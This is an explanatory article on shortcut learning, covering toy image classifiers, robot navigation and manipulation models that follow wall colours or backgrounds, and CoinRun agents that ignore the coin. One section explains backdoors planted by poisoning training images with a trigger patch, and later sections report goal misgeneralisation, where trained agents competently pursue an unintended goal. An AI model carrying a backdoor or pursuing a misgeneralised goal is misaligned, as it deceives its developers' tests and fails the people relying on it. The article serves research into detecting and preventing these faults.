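# Why neural networks use walls, floors and backgrounds instead of the target object, and how this relates to backdoors

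## What are shortcuts and backdoors in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples, comparing its answers with answers that people have supplied, and adjusting the weights until the two mostly agree. This works well, but it doesn't determine what the trained network responds to. If a network labels photographs of cows correctly, it may be responding to the cow, or to the grass if most of the cows in the training photographs stood on grass.

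*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" to mean a rule, like the one about grass, that scores well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. A backdoor is a related fault, usually planted by an attacker, that makes an otherwise normal network give a particular answer when the input contains a particular pattern. A network can pass every test its developers run and still have either fault.

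### From pixels to an answer

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness, or as three such grids if the image is in colour. A convolutional network (CNN), long the standard design for images, processes the grid in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small squares of weights, perhaps five by five. The layer slides each filter over the image, and at each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights in its left half and negative weights in its right half gives a large sum where a bright area has a dark one to its right, and a sum near zero on a blank wall. The sums form a new grid that shows where the pattern occurs in the image. The layer sets negative sums to zero, and the next layer slides its own filters over the resulting grids.

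Each layer works on the output of the one before, so later filters respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier filters detect. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes this progression in GoogLeNet, a well-known CNN, as edges, then textures, then larger patterns, then parts of objects. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network has learned to detect and represent internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the same network, also called InceptionV1, and reports curve detectors in an early layer and a dog-head detector in a later one. It also shows the network combining wheels and windows to detect a car. The paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about how far this tidy picture holds. One complication is a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

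Near the end, many CNNs average each feature map over the whole image, which leaves one number per feature. A final layer then computes a score for each possible answer as a weighted sum of those numbers, and the network picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose one number measures how much of the image looks like an udder and another how much looks like grass. The calculation doesn't distinguish features that are part of the cow from features of the background. Both numbers have a weight in the score for "cow", and training sets the size of each weight.

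### What training rewards

A round of training goes as follows. The network receives a batch of images and produces answers. A formula called the loss function compares the answers with the correct labels and returns a number, which is high when the answers are bad. An optimiser works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. After many rounds the result is a function f with a low average loss on the training data:

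R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an image, Y its label, ℓ the loss on a single image, and E the average over images of the kind in the training set. The loss depends on f's answers, not on how f reaches them, so every rule that gives the right answers has the same loss.

A training procedure can usually return many different functions with equally good scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a procedure underspecified. They argue that if it selects only on the score, it returns an arbitrary one of these functions, even when one that works as intended is among them. They found that training runs differing only in the random seed could produce networks with different shortcuts. The network's design and the optimiser still influence which function is returned, often favouring the simpler cue,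 so the choice is not entirely arbitrary. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a small network.

A cue is any property of a scene that a network could use to get the right answer, such as an object's shape or the colour of the wall behind it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains why some cues are the wrong ones, using the example of a network that must sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The network receives images and labels, but no definition of either group. In the training photographs, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The link between water and the label "waterbird" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses such a link.

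What counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant cue and the bird the spurious one. The survey rejects a definition that requires a spurious cue to be a poor predictor, since a cue can accompany the label in every training image and still be irrelevant to the task.

Spurious correlations also differ in where they come from. Waterbirds spend their time near water, so even a fair sample of photographs would link them to water backgrounds. Other correlations arise from how the data was collected. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the label in that dataset but not in others.

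It also matters whether the intended cue would have been enough to get every label right. D'Amour and colleagues cite a CNN for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, a network that ignores the ink will be less accurate on the training data, and training pushes it towards using the ink. In a photograph of a cow, the cow alone is enough to determine the label. A rule that uses only the cow can therefore be fully accurate, but training does not favour that rule over others that fit the data equally well.

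### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of this last situation. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a white star and half with a white moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network had three layers and was "fully connected", so it had a separate weight for every pixel instead of a filter that slides across the image. It reached 100% accuracy in training.

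At least three rules would produce that result. The network could classify by shape, which is the rule most people would have in mind. It could count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. It could also classify by position, though that rule is not especially simple. The top half of the canvas and the left half each contain both stars and moons, so the network has to combine horizontal and vertical position.

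People usually test a trained network on images they set aside at random before training. This test can reveal that a network has only memorised its training images, but not which of the three rules it has learned. The set-aside images come from the same process as the training images, so their stars also lie in the star quarters. The rule about position and the rule about shape therefore give the same answer on every image, no matter how many such images are tested.

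Geirhos and colleagues made 2,000 test images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere, and the network's accuracy fell to 51.0%. The network was probably not guessing, even though this is about the accuracy expected from chance. Roughly half the shapes must have landed in the quarters of the image where they had appeared in training, and the network did very well on images like those. For its overall accuracy to be 51%, it must have been wrong about nearly all the rest, as it would be if it classified the shapes by position.

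The change from fixed to random positions is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later used on. Shifts also happen unintentionally. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more of it than others.

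Geirhos and colleagues also trained a CNN on the same star and moon images, and it scored 100% both in training and on the test with random positions. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere and, in this design, averages the results over the whole image, so information about position should be lost. The researchers say this design rules out the position shortcut.

That is true of their example but not of CNNs in general. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that a CNN can recover position from the edges of the image. A filter near the border extends past the edge, so the image is usually surrounded with zeros. If the filter is five pixels wide and its centre stays on the image, an interior pixel passes under all five of its columns, while a pixel at the edge passes under only three. A network can use this difference by learning a filter whose response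 to a pattern falls outside the image on one side but not on the other. Later layers cover wider areas, so the position information spreads inwards. One standard network could still tell two positions apart behind a border 128 pixels wide, which is further from the edge than any point in an ordinary 224-pixel image.

Kayhan and van Gemert then trained a four-layer CNN to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, a task in which the pair's position in the image should not matter. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were towards the top, and pairs with green on the left were towards the bottom. On new images with the same arrangement, the network with zeros around the border scored 99.8%. When they swapped the heights, it scored 8.4%.

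This is a conflict test, in which two cues that agreed in training disagree, so the answer shows which one the network follows. It is more informative than scattering the shapes at random. If the new images had merely confused the network, it would have scored about 50%. A score of 8.4% means that on more than nine images in ten, the network answered according to the blocks' height, not their order. Changing the padding so that every pixel passed under the whole filter brought the score to 89.7% on both sets, so position was the cause of the low score. On the ordinary test, the network with the shortcut scored ten points higher than the one without it.

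Conflict tests also work on pictures of real objects. Geirhos and colleagues gave standard networks a picture with the outline of a cat and the texture of elephant skin, and the networks labeled it an elephant.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a learned link that makes a network produce a particular output when the input contains a trigger, which is some pattern or object. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. To create a backdoor, an attacker commonly adds a few altered images to the training set, each with a small coloured patch and the label the attacker wants, such as "horse". After training, the network labels any image with the patch as a horse, whatever else the image contains.

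Formally, a backdoor looks much like the waterbirds example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the trigger as another input feature and the poisoned images as the source of a spurious correlation between that feature and the label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) makes the same connection for text classifiers, arguing that both faults usually leave behaviour intact but cause errors when some artefact is present.

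That description suits a backdoor better than a shortcut. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, because otherwise it would disturb the system's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because the trigger is absent from them. The cue behind a shortcut is common, and a model that relies on it passes those tests because the cue appears alongside the object.

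So the two faults call for different tests. The rule about position was at work on every star and moon that the network classified correctly, and to expose it a tester had only to separate the position from the shape. A backdoor contributes nothing to the network's correct answers on clean images. To expose it by testing, someone has to present the trigger, and the attacker is the one who knows what the trigger is. (A backdoor can also arise from ordinary data with no attacker involved, which makes the boundary less sharp than these definitions suggest.)

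### Shortcuts in animals

Psychologists who study animals call shortcut learning "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with an anecdote about rats that learned to navigate a complex maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was puzzling, because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. As the story goes, the rats were telling the walls apart entirely by the smell of the different paints, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart. Geirhos and colleagues cite no published experiment; one of them heard the story from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of their paper in The Gradient, places the laboratory at the University of Oxford.

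## Does a robot trained to find furniture learn the furniture or the wall colour?

If the story about the rats is true, they found their way through the maze by the paint on its walls. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) gave a simulated robot a similar cue. They trained it to find household objects in houses where each type of room had its own wall colour, and then repainted the rooms.

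The task is object-goal navigation. The robot, which researchers call an agent, starts at a random place in an unfamiliar house and receives the name of an object, such as "bed". It navigates using only colour images from a forward-facing camera. At each of up to 500 steps, it can move ahead about 25 centimetres, turn left or right by about 30 degrees, tilt the camera up or down, or declare that it is done. The agent succeeds only if it declares itself done within a metre of the object and with the object in view.

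The agent consists of two networks. The first is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained on a very large collection of images and captions from the internet. One half turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training gave images and matching descriptions similar embeddings. The image half is a ResNet-50, a standard CNN, and it was frozen, meaning that its weights stayed fixed while the agent learned to navigate. The second network has a memory of earlier steps and chooses the action based on CLIP's output and the name of the target.

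Only the second network learned, through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that the agent collects more reward. The agent earned reward for getting closer to the target than it had been so far in that episode, lost 0.01 at every step, and earned 10 for a success. Like the loss function of an image classifier, this reward depends only on results, so an agent that recognises beds earns the same as one that heads for green walls if both reach the bed equally fast.

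### The houses

The 20 training houses came from ProcTHOR-10k, a set of 10,000 computer-generated homes. Each training house had a living room with blue walls, a kitchen with red walls and a bedroom with green walls. Each also had exactly one of each of the nine possible targets. The fridge, kettle and apple were always in the kitchen; the sofa, television and newspaper in the living room; and the bed, dresser and alarm clock in the bedroom.

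Hoftijzer and colleagues removed nearly all other variation. They used one 3D model for all the sofas, one for all the beds and one for all the doors, and took out windows and wall decorations. They tested on five new floor plans, so memorising where the bed was would not help an agent. Every test condition used the same five floor plans, so a difference between conditions has to come from the paint. Each condition had 1,080 episodes, spread evenly over the floor plans, colourings and nine targets.

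The furniture was identical, so the agent had only one kind of bed to learn, and that bed was in every green room. Its appearance was as dependable a cue as the wall colour. If the agent relied on colour, the variety of beds in the real world can't explain why.

### Repainting the rooms

Alongside the success rate, the researchers measured how direct the agent's route was, using a standard score called SPL (success weighted by path length):

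SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. For episode i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the object, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. A failure adds nothing to the sum, and a success by a route twice as long as necessary adds one half. Even a person could not score 1 without knowing in advance where the object was.

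In new houses with the training colours, the agent succeeded in 68% of episodes and had an SPL of 0.39. When the researchers repainted only the room that held the target, success fell to 30% and SPL to 0.13. The agent's successful routes also became less direct. Their average directness, which is SPL divided by the success rate, fell from about 0.57 to 0.43. Repainting a second and third room lowered the averages further.

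The agent clearly depended on the wall colours, but we can't tell how from these numbers. It may have looked for red walls when it needed a fridge, which would fail if no room was red. Or the green kitchen may have disrupted the network because the agent had seen green walls before, but never in a kitchen.

To tell these explanations apart, Hoftijzer and colleagues compared two ways of repainting the other rooms. Suppose the target is the fridge, and the kitchen, which was red in training, is now green. The researchers also repaint the living room, which used to be blue. If they paint it green, the house has no red room, and they call the change nondeceptive. If they paint it red, the house has a red room without a fridge, and they call the change deceptive. Both houses have two rooms in the wrong colour, so they are about equally strange. If strangeness is the problem, the agent should do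 about equally badly in both, but if the agent follows the colour, it should do worse in the deceptive house, because it will go to the red living room.

The agent had lower success and SPL with the deceptive changes, and it ended up further from the target. A deceptive change did more harm than several nondeceptive ones. The deceptive episodes were also shorter, which is hard to explain if the agent was merely lost. Hoftijzer and colleagues conjecture that the agent went straight to the room with the learned colour, failed to find the object there and gave up without trying the other rooms.

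Some of the recorded routes fit that account. In one test the target was the bed, but the living room was now green and the bedroom was not. From each of two starting points, the agent went into the green living room and ended its search when the sofa came into view, without ever searching the bedroom. In a house with no green room, starting from the same two points, it explored much of the house before failing. These are hand-picked examples, but they suggest that wall colour may have affected more than the choice of room, since a large piece of furniture in a green room was apparently enough for the agent to stop looking for a bed.

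The agent had learned more than the wall colour. It still succeeded in 30% of episodes when the target's room was the wrong colour, and to succeed it had to stop near the target with it in view. It could probably recognise some targets, or the things around them, once it happened to get close.

### What the classifier used

In a longer journal version, *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (2024), the same researchers looked for the origin of the shortcut in CLIP's embeddings. They collected 200 camera images of each room type in the colour it had during training, and trained a small classifier to identify the room type from an image's embedding. They then tested the classifier on images of rooms in the other colours.

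The classifier was right on 16.8% of the images that showed furniture or other objects, about half the accuracy of guessing at random among three rooms. It labelled 94.2% of the images of green kitchens as bedrooms. It was never right on images of bare walls, floor and ceiling, but those images contained little besides colour.

The experiment shows that wall colour was easy to read from CLIP's embeddings, which is a weaker claim than Hoftijzer and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's representations encode the shortcut. The classifier was trained on rooms in which colour and type matched perfectly, so it could have learned the shortcut itself even if the embeddings also contained information about the furniture. The researchers' remedy gives good reason to think they did.

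### Changing the colour with words

The remedy, language-based augmentation, uses the fact that CLIP's embeddings of text and images are comparable. Subtract the embedding of "a photo of a red wall" from that of "a photo of a blue wall", and the difference should point roughly from red walls towards blue ones. Adding it to the embedding of a red kitchen should give something like the embedding of a blue kitchen, although nobody has made an image of one. In symbols:

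I′ = I + α(Tₐ − T_b)

Here I is the embedding of the camera image, Tₐ and T_b are the embeddings of two wall descriptions, and α sets the size of the change. The researchers chose α = 50 by trial. Three colours give six ordered pairs, and the system picks one at random at each training step. It doesn't check the wall's actual colour, so in a red kitchen it will sometimes subtract a blue that isn't there. This hardly matters, because the colour information still changes from step to step while the furniture information stays roughly the same, which makes colour an unreliable cue for identifying the room.

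Training the room classifier on altered embeddings raised its accuracy on images with objects from 17% to 50%. The test embeddings were the same unaltered ones as before, so they must already have contained information that could identify the room without its usual wall colour. The first classifier had not used that information.

The navigation test required a different version of the agent, which feeds CLIP's whole embedding directly into the second network and was weaker from the start.

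| Agent | Success, training colours | Success, target's room repainted | SPL, training colours | SPL, target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 68% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Second agent | 45% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Second agent with augmentation | 39% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Repainting the target's room cut the second agent's success by 69% in relative terms without the augmentation and by 23% with it. The augmented agent did slightly worse in houses with the training colours, as expected if it no longer relied on a cue that works there. The augmentation increased training time from 88 to 90 GPU hours.

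The method works only if someone already knows about the unwanted cue and can describe it in words. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that, for wall colour, repainting the training houses at random might work just as well. They intend their method for simulators that are hard to modify and for correlations that are harder to randomise.

The researchers also deliberately created the link between colour and room, made it hold without exception, and kept the number of training houses small. They worry that simulators contain similar links by accident. They suggest that if every kitchen in a simulator had a tiled floor, an agent might learn that fridges are near tiles, but they did not train or test an agent on this example.

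### New surfaces in a familiar house

Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained eight kinds of agent in each of five houses from the same generator. They then tested each agent in the house it had trained in, changing one aspect of the house's appearance at a time and keeping the floor plan, object positions and goal the same. New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings cut average success from 0.94 to 0.66. Average success stayed between 0.89 and 0.94 when they instead changed the lighting, the sky or the look of furniture other than the goal, or added clutter. The effect of new surfaces varied widely between houses, with success falling from 0.96 to 0.87 in one and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another.

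This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the deceptive repainting, because the new surfaces were unfamiliar and did not point to a wrong place. The goal also stayed in one spot throughout training, so an agent could have memorised a route and used the walls as landmarks, which is reasonable in a house that never changes.

One of the eight agents, which learned from raw pixels with no pretrained encoder, had a different weakness. Replacing only the goal object with another of the same type cut its success from 0.94 to 0.58. New surfaces lowered it about as much, to 0.59. What this agent had learned about the furniture was tied to the particular piece it trained with.

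### Robot arms that take instructions

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which start from a large network pretrained on images and text. The models take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on simulated tabletop tasks. New textures on the table and surroundings lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 97.1% to 92.4%, but lowered π0's from 94.2% to 78.5% and the older OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 25.3%. Moving the camera did much more harm, lowering π0's success rate to 15.8%.

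Pretraining may help protect the better models. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that visual changes reduced the success of π0.5, the successor to π0, by 8 to 10% on average, against about 29% for a small model with no pretraining. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that π0.5's success fell almost to zero when coloured paper lay under the object.

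All these tests replace a familiar scene with an unfamiliar one. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a robot with familiar backgrounds that conflict with the instruction. A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a cube and put it on a mat to its left or right, as instructed. In the 400 training demonstrations, the background was brown whenever the correct mat was on the left and white whenever it was on the right. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds, so that, for instance, the instruction to use the left mat came with a white background.

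With the pairs intact, π0 succeeded in 94% of trials and π0.5 in 97%. With the pairs crossed, neither succeeded in any trial. All three trained copies of each model attempted the task that went with the background in every crossed trial. Here the models followed the background instead of the instruction, whereas in the repainted houses wall colour competed with the furniture as a cue. But as in the deceptive houses, the robot carried out the wrong task that the cue indicated, and confusion alone would not produce this error so consistently.

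The outcome depended on the model as well as the data. A smaller model, SmolVLA, learned from the same demonstrations and never followed the background in crossed trials, though it succeeded in only 5% of them. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its pretrained vision-language network with an earlier one from the same family, the model followed the background every time.

The researchers also tested both versions of SmolVLA on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. In one set of demonstrations, only the cup's colour indicated the side, with green cups going right and purple ones left. In crossed trials, SmolVLA never followed the colour, while the modified version did so 17.5% of the time. In a second set, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple, and the rates rose to 27.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for the modified version. The towel was never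 tested without the cup's colour. These figures come from one trained copy per condition, and every experiment involved only two tasks with a link the researchers had planted. A change to the training procedure that made the task harder to read from the visual features brought both rates with the towel down to zero. In the simulated mat task, the same change lowered the rate for π0.5 only from 100% to 39%.

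Other researchers have looked for shortcuts by examining which parts of an image influence a model. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of π0.5, the weight it gives to each part of the image, with regions that a person had marked as relevant. The overlap was 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. Placing unrelated objects on the table cut the model's success, for example from 0.94 to 0.61 on a stacking task. But the average overlap barely changed, at 0.16, so it does little to explain the drop in success. Gerigk and colleagues found another reason for caution when they trained π0 to pay less attention to the image. Camera angle was the misleading cue in their setting, and the model still followed it in 68% of crossed trials.

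In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) blurred parts of the image and measured how the planned path changed, among other methods. In four navigation models, people had marked roughly 40 to 60% of the most influential image area as relevant. The researchers suggest spurious correlations as one possible reason the rest was influential, but they did not test this.

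### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that ordinary robot data already contains such links. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many projects. Each project tends to cover a few tasks in a few scenes, and the scenes hardly overlap between projects. The look of a scene therefore identifies its project, which narrows down the task.

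They calculate that, for two projects with no tasks or viewpoints in common, the link between task and viewpoint has a strength of 4/(C + 4) on a scale from 0 to 1, where C measures the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two projects. If each project has only one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. More variety within each project weakens the link, provided that tasks and viewpoints vary independently. Giving every task its own new viewpoint makes the problem worse, and in one simulated experiment it reduced a model's success on new combinations of the two to zero.

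Using a physical robot arm, Xing and colleagues trained π0 further on two instructions, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the positions, the model succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the instruction it had learned with that camera position. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75% and the model stopped using camera position as a shortcut.

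They had planted that link too, but they also tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, where the links arose from the way the data was collected. In a simulator, they instructed the models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the projects in that dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in a different project. Xing and colleagues did not determine which feature of the scene the models were responding to. It may have been the background, the camera angle, the visible robot arm or some mixture.

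## In a game where the coin always sits beside a wall, what do the networks respond to?

Xing and colleagues showed that their robot models followed something in the scene, but did not find out what it was. Networks that play a video game are easier to study, because researchers can move an object or alter a wall and run the same network again. Several teams have done this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They found that different networks trained on the game respond to different things, even when two networks share most of their layers.

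### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The only reward is a fixed one for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited and an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

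In every ordinary level, the coin sits just in front of the wall at the end. An agent therefore behaves the same way and earns the same reward whether it has learned to get the coin, reach the wall or keep moving right.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and then moved the coin. (A revised version, with Langosco as first author, appeared in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.) The agent has two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor gives a probability for each possible action, and the agent samples its next move from those probabilities. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training compares the results of the actor's moves with that estimate to determine whether they were better or worse than expected. Both outputs use the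 same convolutional layers, and neither has any memory of earlier frames.

The critic's estimate has a simple meaning in this game. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of a CoinRun agent, explains that it amounts to the probability of completing the level, discounted for the time it will take:

V(s) ≈ E[γᵀ]

Here s is the current frame, T is the number of steps until the agent gets the coin, and γ is 0.999. An attempt that never reaches the coin counts as zero. If the agent is certain to get the coin but is 100 steps away, the value is about 0.90, and if the coin is within reach, the value is nearly 1. The critic can therefore lower its error by using anything that indicates the coin is near. In ordinary levels, the end wall indicates this as reliably as the coin itself.

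The agent doesn't use the critic's output when it chooses an action, so the critic's output and the agent's choice of action can come to depend on different cues. Ordinary levels wouldn't reveal this difference.

### Moving the coin

In the test levels, Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random, always somewhere the character could reach. The agent mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, sometimes running into the coin on the way but often passing it. It still avoided obstacles and enemies, so it could still navigate the new levels. *CoinRun videos*, a page of recordings from a later replication, shows such an agent dodging monsters, missing the coin and staying in the level until time runs out, with no reward.

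Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it by comparing behaviour in two sets of environments. Let E be the training levels, E′ the test levels, R the reward the designers intended and R′ some other reward. Write π for the agent's behaviour and π(R) for the behaviour that earns the most of reward R. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if there is an R′ for which

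on E: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

on E′: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R)

In CoinRun, R rewards the first touch of the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The agent behaves as though it were maximising R′ in both sets of levels, but this also maximises R only in training. This is a shortcut in the same sense as in the stars and moons example, with the added condition that the agent remains competent. A lost agent would not satisfy the second line, because its behaviour would not maximise R′ either.

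The definition concerns only behaviour. Koch and colleagues likewise attribute an objective to an agent if doing so helps predict what it will do, without assuming that the network represents the objective internally. "Reach the end of the level" is thus a good description of the agent whether it responds to the wall, to some other sign of the end, or to nothing in particular at the end.

### How much of the coin-collecting is accidental

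A character running to the right will hit many coins by chance, so the success rate alone can't show how much the agent ignores the coin. The 2022 version of the paper therefore includes a baseline with an invisible coin, which the agent can collect only by accident.

Armstrong and colleagues reran the experiment with a different baseline. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. They compared it with a program that has no vision at all and picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. That program got the coin 55.50% of the time. (Their scores differ a good deal from those in the original paper, and one of its authors confirmed to them that the two teams used different baselines.)

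The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be luck over so many levels, but it may not come from seeking the coin. An agent that avoids lava and monsters survives longer and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues checked this by watching the agent play, and saw it go past the coin without turning back. In one level it ended up jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

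Some levels are hard whatever the goal, so the ordinary agent's score should be compared with that of an agent that does seek the coin. The same researchers trained one with a proprietary method called ACE. The method produced two candidate explanations of what the reward was for, a person picked the one that matched the coin, and the agent then practised on levels with moved coins, with that explanation as the basis for its reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The ordinary agent's score is about a fifth of the way from the roughly 55% expected from blind running to the roughly 72% achieved by deliberate collecting.

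### A few misplaced coins

Agents ignored the coin much less often when its position varied in even a small share of training levels. Koch and colleagues trained further agents on sets of levels in which the coin's position was random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and tested each with the coin always random. They separated runs in which the agent died or got stuck from runs in which it missed the coin and reached the end of the level, which is the failure of interest. That failure became rarer as the share of random coins rose. Most of the drop came with the first 2%, which cut the rate to about a third, as adamShimi, a reader of the researchers' blog post, pointed out. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, which the paper doesn't explain.

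An agent that ignores the coin may still hit it in about 59% of random levels, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did. If 2% of training levels place the coin randomly, such an agent would miss only about 0.8% of the coins in training (0.02 × 0.41). With no random coins, ignoring the coin would make it miss none. The result suggests that the network could learn to look for the coin without great difficulty, and that ordinary training gave no extra reward for doing so.

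The misplaced coins don't have to be far from the wall, either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment and got the same result. They then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. That agent went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one. Going right still mostly worked in training, because the coin was always towards the right, but the wall no longer marked the coin's exact place and running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward.

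### Cheese, gems and keys

Koch and colleagues found the same failure in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, in a new maze each time. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to that corner. They suggest the agent learned to go to the corner rather than the cheese because that rule is simple in terms of actions, like "move right" in CoinRun. As adamShimi objected, the comparison isn't exact. A character in CoinRun can mostly hold one direction, but an agent in a maze has to find a route, which may lead down and left before it leads up and right.

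To see what an agent does when it can't rely on position, the researchers trained another one to reach a yellow gem placed at random in the maze. They then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent sometimes got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it nearly always went to the yellow star. It had learned the object's colour rather than its shape. This is a conflict test like the one with the cat and the elephant skin, except that neither choice is clearly wrong, because the agent would have earned the same reward in training by seeking yellow objects or by seeking gems.

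In a third game, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, a display in the corner of the screen. So the agent was responding to pictures of keys, even those outside the maze.

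### The wall or the direction

Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers changed their explanation of what the CoinRun agent responds to instead of the coin, because they moved from looking at pictures of the network's sensitivity to altering the game.

The early evidence came from attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *Understanding RL Vision* applied these tools to its own agent in ordinary levels. The agent's critic seemed to attach positive value to the coin, and an internal feature appeared to detect coins, which suggested that the agent had learned to pursue the coin. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) tested this in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, by running the same published agent in levels with moved coins. The agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, as their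 own agent did.

jbkjr and Langosco then made new maps in levels where the coin had been moved. The coin mostly no longer received positive value. Several features responded to coins, but each in combination with something else, such as a buzzsaw or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive and found a plot of the critic's estimate over one full attempt more informative. The estimate may have risen a little for the coin, but it rose far more as the character came within sight of the right-hand wall.

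In a comment under the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the work by saying that the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) pay much more attention to the right wall than to the coin. His summary goes beyond the maps in the paper's appendix, which show only the critic. The researchers computed how much the critic's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then blurred the result. The end wall stood out in both the training and the test levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. The direction of the effect was hard to trust, since a deadly buzzsaw sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate. Koch and colleagues concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

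Jacob Hilton, first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, also cautioned in the comments that the levels with moved coins differed from the agent's training levels in more than the coin's position. The study's agent was trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from a later version that looks slightly different. He added that the coin may have a weaker effect either because the early layers detect a moved coin less well or because the later layers give less weight to a coin that the early layers have detected.

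For the 2022 version, the researchers changed the scene instead and studied the critic and the actor separately. They compared the critic's estimates with and without the coin in a sample of 950. The comparison indicated that the critic assigned value to the place beside the end wall.

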